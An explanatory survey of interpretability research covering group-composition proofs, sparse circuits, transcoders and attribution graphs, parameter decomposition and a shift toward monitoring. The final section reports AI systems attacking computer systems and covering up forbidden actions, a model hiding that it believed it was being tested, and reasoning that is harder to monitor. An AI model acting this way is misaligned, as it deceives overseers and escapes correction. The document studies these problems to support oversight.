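In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron in such networks to specialise in a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if it involves complex numbers). They also prove that each neuron's left, right and output weights line up in a simple way, closely matching a pattern Wu and colleagues had found by inspection. The theorem covers a simplified version of training on the complete multiplication table, with neurons that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU.

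It does not predict which representations a given network will learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem and notes that researchers still find out only after training. The number of neurons a circuit needs roughly indicates how often networks learn it, but not which circuit a given network will learn.

Multiplication on a clock shows how much an explanation depends on choosing the right parts. Researchers who looked for the rotations used in addition found that a network needed all of them, and concluded that it used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple pattern by writing each number as a power. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. We multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵. This equals 5 on that clock, and so does 2 × 6 = 12. In terms of exponents, the network is again adding on a clock, and only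 a few rotations matter.

This works when the number of hours is prime. On a 6-hour clock, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both give 2, so we can't undo multiplication by 2, and the numbers do not form a group. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) found that transformers trained on some clocks of this kind seem to divide the numbers into separate classes and use a local version of the matrix method within each class. This accounts for much, but not all, of what the networks learn. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studies an infinite group and cites the dispute over matrices and cosets as an example of experts disagreeing about what a network has learned.

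### Proofs without a person to write them

Gross, Yip, Wu and their colleagues had to write a new kind of proof for each new task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the main bottleneck and outlines a way to generate proofs automatically. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a single set of features to describe the activations of many layers. The proposed proof goes through a network layer by layer and bounds the error that builds up.

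Each layer adds error partly because features interact. If two features feed into the same neuron, ReLU's response to their sum can differ from the sum of its responses to each. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions on a small language model that writes children's stories. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer then preserved 63% of what the crosscoder's full description of that layer achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty.

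The proof gives a useful bound within a single layer of neurons, but for the whole language model the accumulated errors are still so large that it guarantees nothing.

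## Sparse circuits in language models: explaining a replacement or the original

Researchers have traced a few behaviours of language models step by step, but nobody can yet prove much about a whole model from an account of its parts. To trace a behaviour, researchers usually make the parts easier to read first. Some train a model with very few connections, and others build a readable imitation of an existing model and study that.

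### Closing a quotation mark

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had only a few connections.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Every layer of a transformer reads numbers from the tokens' vectors and adds numbers to them. Gao and colleagues found that their model does the task in two steps:

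1. At the opening mark, the first layer of neurons computes two numbers. The "detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. The "type" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head in a later layer gives most weight to the token with a high detector value and copies its type. A positive type makes a double mark the likely next token, and a negative type makes a single mark likely.

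The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, where a node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. To test each circuit, the researchers froze all nodes outside it at their average values on the training data. The quotation circuit still did the task almost perfectly. When they instead removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, the model did much worse.

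The removal test matters because a model can contain several circuits for one task, as GPT-2 does for indirect objects. If this model had a spare circuit for quotation marks, removing the one the researchers found should have barely affected its performance.

Freezing nodes at their averages is still an imperfect test, and Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. The labels also don't cover everything the components do. This task uses nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the network, and on the full training data some of the nodes also respond to things other than quotation marks.

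### Lists that fool the model

The researchers used a second circuit to predict mistakes. The model must close a Python list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

An average is a poor way to count. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15.

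| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

The full model made both kinds of mistake. Ordinary dense models of similar ability, which have few zero weights, also failed on long lists. These failures are better evidence than another success on the original task, because the researchers worked out from the circuit which unusual inputs would cause trouble. But the dense models could be making the same mistake for a different reason.

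Across 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic's researchers had instead studied a commercial model by analyzing an imitation of it.

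In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the answer on a particular prompt. In this graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital, and together these features lead to "Austin".

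A model could also have memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions about Dallas and capitals, without any step for Texas. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features inside the model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a similar test on the prompt "the opposite of small is". When the researchers replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model answered "little" instead of "large".

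These swaps change the original model, so they show that it can use a state standing for Texas or California to choose a capital. They don't test every arrow in the graph, and the researchers calculated those arrows from an imitation of the model.

### Building the imitation

The imitation replaces the layers of neurons, which are hard to read because one feature usually involves many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders for this purpose in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder is a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time, trained to reproduce the original layer's outputs from the same inputs. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network gets from one point to the next. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders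 on sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

Transcoders also make connections between features easier to follow. One feature's influence on another splits into a part that depends on the input, such as how active the first feature is, and a part that depends only on the weights and so is the same for every input.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. A single feature can therefore represent a computation that the original model spreads over several layers. This makes the replacement much larger. For an 18-layer model, ordinary transcoders need 18 sets of output weights, while a cross-layer transcoder needs 18 × 19 / 2 = 171.

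To make a graph for one prompt, the researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The influences on each feature then add together. But such a graph cannot explain why an attention head focused on "Dallas", whereas the detector in the quotation circuit explains where the attention head focuses.

### What the error terms absorb

The largest cross-layer transcoder agreed with the original model on the most likely next token for only 50% of prompts, according to *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the paper.

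Attribution graphs use a different version, the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on the prompt under study. Goodfire, an interpretability company, explains in its replication of the method that this model adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. If a layer's true output is 10 and the features produce 7, the researchers add an error term of 3.

The perfect match is therefore not evidence for the explanation. An imitation with no features would also match if its error term were 10. To judge a graph, we need to know how much of the answer depends on named features and how much on error terms, which have no explanation. The error terms are also fixed for one prompt. If we change a feature, the transcoder's real error may change, but the error term in the graph stays at 3.

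Earlier replacements had similar problems. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq argued that the usual way of reporting results hid this. A 0.5 rise in loss is much worse when the loss starts at 1.5 than when it starts at 4.5, because the last improvements are the hardest to achieve.

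### Five levels of refinement

Gauderis and colleagues sort interpretability methods into five levels by how closely the parts of an explanation must follow the parts of the original model.

| Level | Example | What the new parts must match | What the method loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal parts | Saliency maps | Nothing inside the model | The difference between mechanisms with the same behaviour |
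| The architecture's own parts | Attention heads | They are the original parts | Units that cross the boundaries between parts or fill only some of a part |
| Part-by-part replacement | Transcoders | Each original part separately | Patterns spread over several parts |
| Whole-model replacement | Attribution graphs | Only the behaviour of the whole | The link between a new part and any particular original part |
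| Built to be sparse | Weight-sparse transformers | Nothing, since there is no original | Any claim about an existing model |

Researchers have more freedom to find readable parts further down the table from attention heads, but it is harder to say what those parts correspond to in the original. For example, if only the whole has to match, the front-first addition program is a perfect replacement for the back-first one, even though its a+b corresponds to nothing in the back-first program. Gauderis and colleagues say that connecting a new part to a particular place in the original requires a further property that both models share, such as layers that pass information by adding to the same vectors.

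Cross-layer transcoders are a little more constrained than the table suggests, because their training also pushes them to reproduce each layer's output. But a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output while computing it differently from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small model that computes with true/false values and whose workings the researchers knew. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the model's multi-step calculations with sums of single steps.

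Suppose, to simplify the Dallas example, that the original model's first layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and its second turns "Texas" into "Austin". In the imitation, a cross-layer feature that reads "Dallas" can write "Texas" into the output of the first layer and "Austin" into the output of the second. Both outputs are correct, but "Austin" no longer depends on "Texas". Deleting "Texas" between the layers therefore removes "Austin" from the original but not from the imitation.

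Training can even favour the shortcut, because it needs one active feature where the true account needs two, and the usual penalties encourage fewer active features. An ordinary transcoder for the second layer can't take this shortcut because it only receives that layer's input. The paper also reports early signs of the problem in real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

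This problem probably doesn't undermine the Dallas graph, since the shortcut hides intermediate steps and the graph shows one. The swap to California is also evidence that the original model takes that step. But a graph that shows no intermediate step is only weak evidence that the model doesn't take one.

### Bridges from sparse to dense

A weight-sparse transformer doesn't have this problem, because its circuits describe the model that actually runs. But few people need to understand that particular model. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one.

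"Bridges" connect the two models before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. One half of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also requires that a run that begins in one model and crosses to the other gives nearly the same output as the dense model alone.

The researchers then gave both models text with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the type value to what it would be for a single mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. In another task, the models should continue "while True" with a colon and "return True" with a new line. Changing a value in the sparse model again moved the dense model towards the other answer, but less strongly.

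The dense model in these experiments had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The changes show that a readable value in the sparse model corresponds to something that can control the dense one, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps. The bridges and the sparse model were also both trained to produce this kind of match. A stronger test would be to swap several intermediate values in the dense model and check each effect against the sparse circuit.

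For now, sparse and dense models differ most clearly in how readable they are. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in two sparse models and two dense ones. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an understandable role, a far larger share than in the dense models. This measure is more useful than one that includes the zeros. Zeros are trivially interpretable, as the paper notes, so counting them would make a model with 999 zeros in every 1,000 weights at least 99.9% interpretable even if no one had explained any of its nonzero weights.

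### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition keeps the model and splits its weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. It aims to find simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input.

| Piece | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2a + 2b | 2a + 2b |
| Difference | a − b | b − a |
| Total | 3a + b | a + 3b |

If a and b are always either equal or opposite, each input needs only one piece, the "sum" piece when they are equal and the "difference" piece when they are opposite. But all four of the original weights are used on every input except zero, and no single weight represents either of the two mechanisms that the split reveals.

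The best split depends on the inputs. If at least one of a and b is zero on each input, it is better to have one piece for a, with outputs 3a and a, and another for b, with outputs b and 3b. Both splits add up to the same weights, so we can't choose between them by checking that they match the original exactly. Researchers also have to show that the inputs they used are typical of those the model will receive.

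Early versions of the method required too much computation for all but very small models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made it more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Their method predicts which pieces an input needs, turns the others down by random amounts, and checks that the output stays nearly the same. This builds a kind of ablation test into the search, so the pieces must add up to the original weights and also pass this check under many different interventions. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also decomposes weights, to find circuits with less computation.

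Parameter decomposition avoids the main weakness of whole-model replacement, since every piece is part of the original weights. Researchers still have to explain what each piece does and how pieces in different layers combine.

### Layers that multiply out

Combining layers is difficult partly because functions like ReLU make the effect of one input depend on the others. As a result, we cannot work out what two layers do together just by multiplying their weights.

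A bilinear layer has no such function. Each of its units computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. If the sums are a + b and a − b, the unit's output is

(a + b)(a − b) = a² − b²

This describes the unit exactly on every input. The coefficients of a², ab and b² are 1, 0 and −1, so the output depends on the squares of the inputs but has no term for their product. If we add a second layer, we can substitute the first layer's formula into the second's and multiply out again.

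The formulas grow quickly with depth. One layer multiplies two inputs at a time, two layers up to four, and ten layers up to 1,024. Tensor networks keep such a formula manageable by storing it as many small connected tables instead of one enormous table. Gauderis and colleagues think tensor networks could make the automatic search for good decompositions practical, because a description's error and length would both be easy to calculate. They cite early results that point in this direction.

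Exact formulas have two drawbacks. Existing language models do not consist of bilinear layers, so researchers must train new models or replace parts of old ones. Multiplying out the layers also removes the intermediate steps. A network that computes a + b and a − b and multiplies them has the same formula as one that computes a² and b² and subtracts the second from the first. To tell which of these a network does, we have to keep its layers separate. The formula can then confirm that the layers combine correctly.

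### Monitoring models or explaining them fully

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that complete explanations were no longer its main goal. For years, it had tried to decompose models into understandable parts and describe how these parts produce behaviour. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of detail.

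One reason is that people can see less of how models reason. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and they can't wait for a complete account of its circuits.

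Lindsey also says that such an account has proved difficult to produce, while translating a model's internal states into text has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

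This resembles compositional faithfulness, which requires that we can rebuild a part from its label. But the two models are trained together, so they could come to use words with unusual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. The method also describes states, not the steps between them. The states may be enough for a monitor, for example to detect that a model represents its situation as a possible test, but explaining why it does so also requires the steps.

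Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure practical progress.

Others think it is too early to give up on detailed explanations. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. They also suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model for a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. They admit that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

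In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues more optimistically that researchers can often study a network's own neurons without a replacement. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

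Cammarata blames most of the confusion on weak tools and InceptionV1's design. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer seemed interpretable, but 99–100% were easy to interpret in a version with a better design and the same size and training data. Cammarata also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

Some of the evidence for language models comes from a related study by Goodfire, where Cammarata works. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, most neurons had a single kind of use, and automatic descriptions predicted when neurons would be active.

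If this holds up, it would remove the gap between the replacement and the original, because the explanation would use the original's own parts. But understanding individual neurons doesn't explain how they work together. Automatic descriptions have also scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones, so the last result needs to be compared with the same test on a random network. A 2.9% rise in loss can matter too, as Bushnaq's point about small losses shows.

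Christopher Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. testingthewaters recalls that one of the original reasons for studying circuits was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tested. Descriptions that work on ordinary text are weak evidence that researchers can do this. The bracket circuit is stronger evidence, though on a very small scale, because researchers used it to predict how a model would fail on lists it had not yet been given.
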